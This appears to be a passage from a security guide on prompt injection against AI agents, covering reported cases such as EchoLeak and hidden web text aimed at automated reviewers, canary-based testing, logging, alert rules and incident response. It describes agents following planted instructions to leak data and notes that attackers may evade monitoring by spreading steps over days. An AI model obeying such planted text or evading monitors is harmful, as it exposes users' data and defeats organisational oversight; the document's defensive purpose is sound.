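Many well-known attacks on agents are demonstrations by researchers who owned the accounts involved. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without any action by the user. Its CVE number, CVE-2025-32711, only identifies the flaw and isn't evidence that criminals used it. The NSA includes the WhatsApp and GitHub attacks among its examples of real-world MCP security problems. Both involved real software, but Invariant Labs carried them out as demonstrations.

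Security companies also look for planted instructions on the public web. In March 2026, Unit 42 described live websites containing hidden text for AI systems. On one scam page, the text was meant to get an automated ad reviewer to approve the page. Google researchers who searched an archive of web pages found many pranks and attempts to influence what AI tools write. Most of the malicious examples they found were crude.

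A detection of this kind shows that someone put the text there, but not that an agent read it, followed it or caused harm. Counts can also mislead, because one template copied to 500 pages may appear as 500 detections, and a scanner may mistake examples in an article about prompt injection for attacks.

Evidence from victims' computers is stronger. In the Downloads-folder case that Forever Security found, the customer's agent followed the planted text, but security software stopped the malware installation. The case therefore confirms an attempted attack but doesn't show that it caused a loss.

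The clearest cases of real attacks, the postmark-mcp package and the exploited login check in LiteLLM, didn't need prompt injection.

Cross also cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. This suggests that some organisations have traced losses to prompt injection, but an average cost doesn't show how common these breaches are.

The small number of confirmed cases isn't good evidence that attacks are rare. An agent that leaks a file uses a valid login and a permitted tool, so the service's records look normal. According to the NSA, many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only basic operating data, and their owners might never learn of an attack.

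### Testing the organisation's own agent

Testers work through the inventory of connections and plant a harmless instruction in each source that outsiders can write to. They then check whether the agent follows it. The tests should use separate accounts filled with invented data, so that a successful attack can't expose real data.

Each invented record can contain a unique string, often called a canary. If the string turns up in a message or a web request, the agent has leaked the record. Exact matching misses paraphrased leaks, so a person should also read a sample of the outgoing messages.

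The tester then gives the agent its ordinary tasks with the same safeguards on. Without this test, the organisation may discover only after launch that a filter blocks half of its legitimate email, and employees will look for ways to switch the filter off.

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 different attempts without a success to be reasonably confident that an attack works less than 1% of the time. Repeating three attacks 100 times each is much weaker evidence. Few small organisations can write 300 good attacks for every connection, which is another reason to rely on narrow permissions for anything that could cause serious harm.

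### Logging calls and raising alerts

After an attack, investigators have to reconstruct what the agent did, and the user may have seen only its final answer. Each log entry should record the user, the agent, the tool and its server, the exact parameters, the time, and who or what approved the call. The NSA also recommends storing a hash of the result where feasible. Investigators can then check whether a saved copy of the result has changed, and the log doesn't have to contain the private text.

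Parameters can contain private text, so few people should have access to the log, and the software should remove passwords and tokens before saving an entry. The agent must not be able to edit the log, since an attacker who controls the agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

An attack may cross several tools or protocols, so log entries need a common task ID. Mahapatra's test system used a practical format, with MCP requests and results, A2A messages and artifacts, and changes in task state in one ordered record.

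Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find an invoice, and the log contains these calls:

| Time | User | Agent | Tool | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Employee 12 | Office assistant | Mail search | "invoice" |
| 09:14:06 | Employee 12 | Office assistant | Folder reader | Supplier contract |
| 09:14:11 | Employee 12 | Office assistant | Web reader | A new domain, with 4,000 characters in the address |

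Each call uses a permitted tool, but together the calls look suspicious. The assistant didn't need to open a contract to find an invoice, and five seconds after opening the contract, it sent a long address to an unfamiliar website. An alert should trigger when an agent reads private data and then contacts a new destination.

The NSA recommends alerts for repeated or malformed requests, authorization failures and unexpected tool calls. Sending the logs to the organisation's existing security monitoring system lets staff compare them with other events, such as a login from an unusual place.

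Too many alerts make a monitoring system useless. If a company's agents make 10,000 calls a day and a rule wrongly flags 1% of them, staff get 100 false alarms daily. Rules that flag sequences of calls usually produce fewer false alarms than rules that flag single calls, but an attacker may evade them by spreading the steps over several days.

### Responding to an attack

When an alert looks genuine, the first job is to pause the agent and save its logs, memory, settings and tool definitions. Deleting a suspicious memory entry before copying it could destroy the only record of how the attack began. The response then continues in this order:

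1. Revoke the agent's tokens, including refresh tokens, and end its browser sessions. Closing the browser isn't enough, because the website may still accept the cookie. The user should choose "log out of all devices" on each affected site, from a computer the agent can't control. If the agent could read email, the user should secure the mailbox first and then change the password of any account that someone could have reset through it. The user should also look for new forwarding rules, recovery addresses and connected applications, which could let an attacker back in. Staff should learn the steps for each service before an incident, since the NSA notes that MCP doesn't specify how revocation works.

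2. Clear poisoned memory. This includes saved facts, chat history, browser history and instruction files, if the agent can read them. When nobody knows which entry came from the attacker, it is safer to restore a copy from before the attack or start again with an empty memory. Staff must also remove the original email, document or calendar invitation, or the agent may read the same instructions again on its first day back.

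3. Restore the approved tool list. Staff compare every server, definition, skill and standing approval with the last reviewed version, and remove anything they don't recognise. A familiar name isn't enough, since an approved server may have changed. If an update caused the attack, staff should return to the earlier pinned version and not install the newest one automatically.

4. Retest before reconnecting real accounts. The tester repeats the original attack with invented data, tries variations and checks that ordinary tasks still work. The agent then gets new tokens, with narrower scopes if the old ones allowed more than its work required. Reconnecting one account at a time makes it easier to find the cause if the problem returns.

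Staff also have to deal with whatever the agent did before they stopped it. They may need to cancel payments, restore files or notify people whose data leaked. They shouldn't simply rerun interrupted tasks. The NSA points out that MCP doesn't ensure that a repeated call has the same effect as a single one, so an agent that retries a payment could pay the supplier twice.

The organisation should then add the attack to its regular tests. Staff can rerun it whenever the model, a tool server or the host changes, because an update to any of them can bring back a weakness that the last test didn't find.
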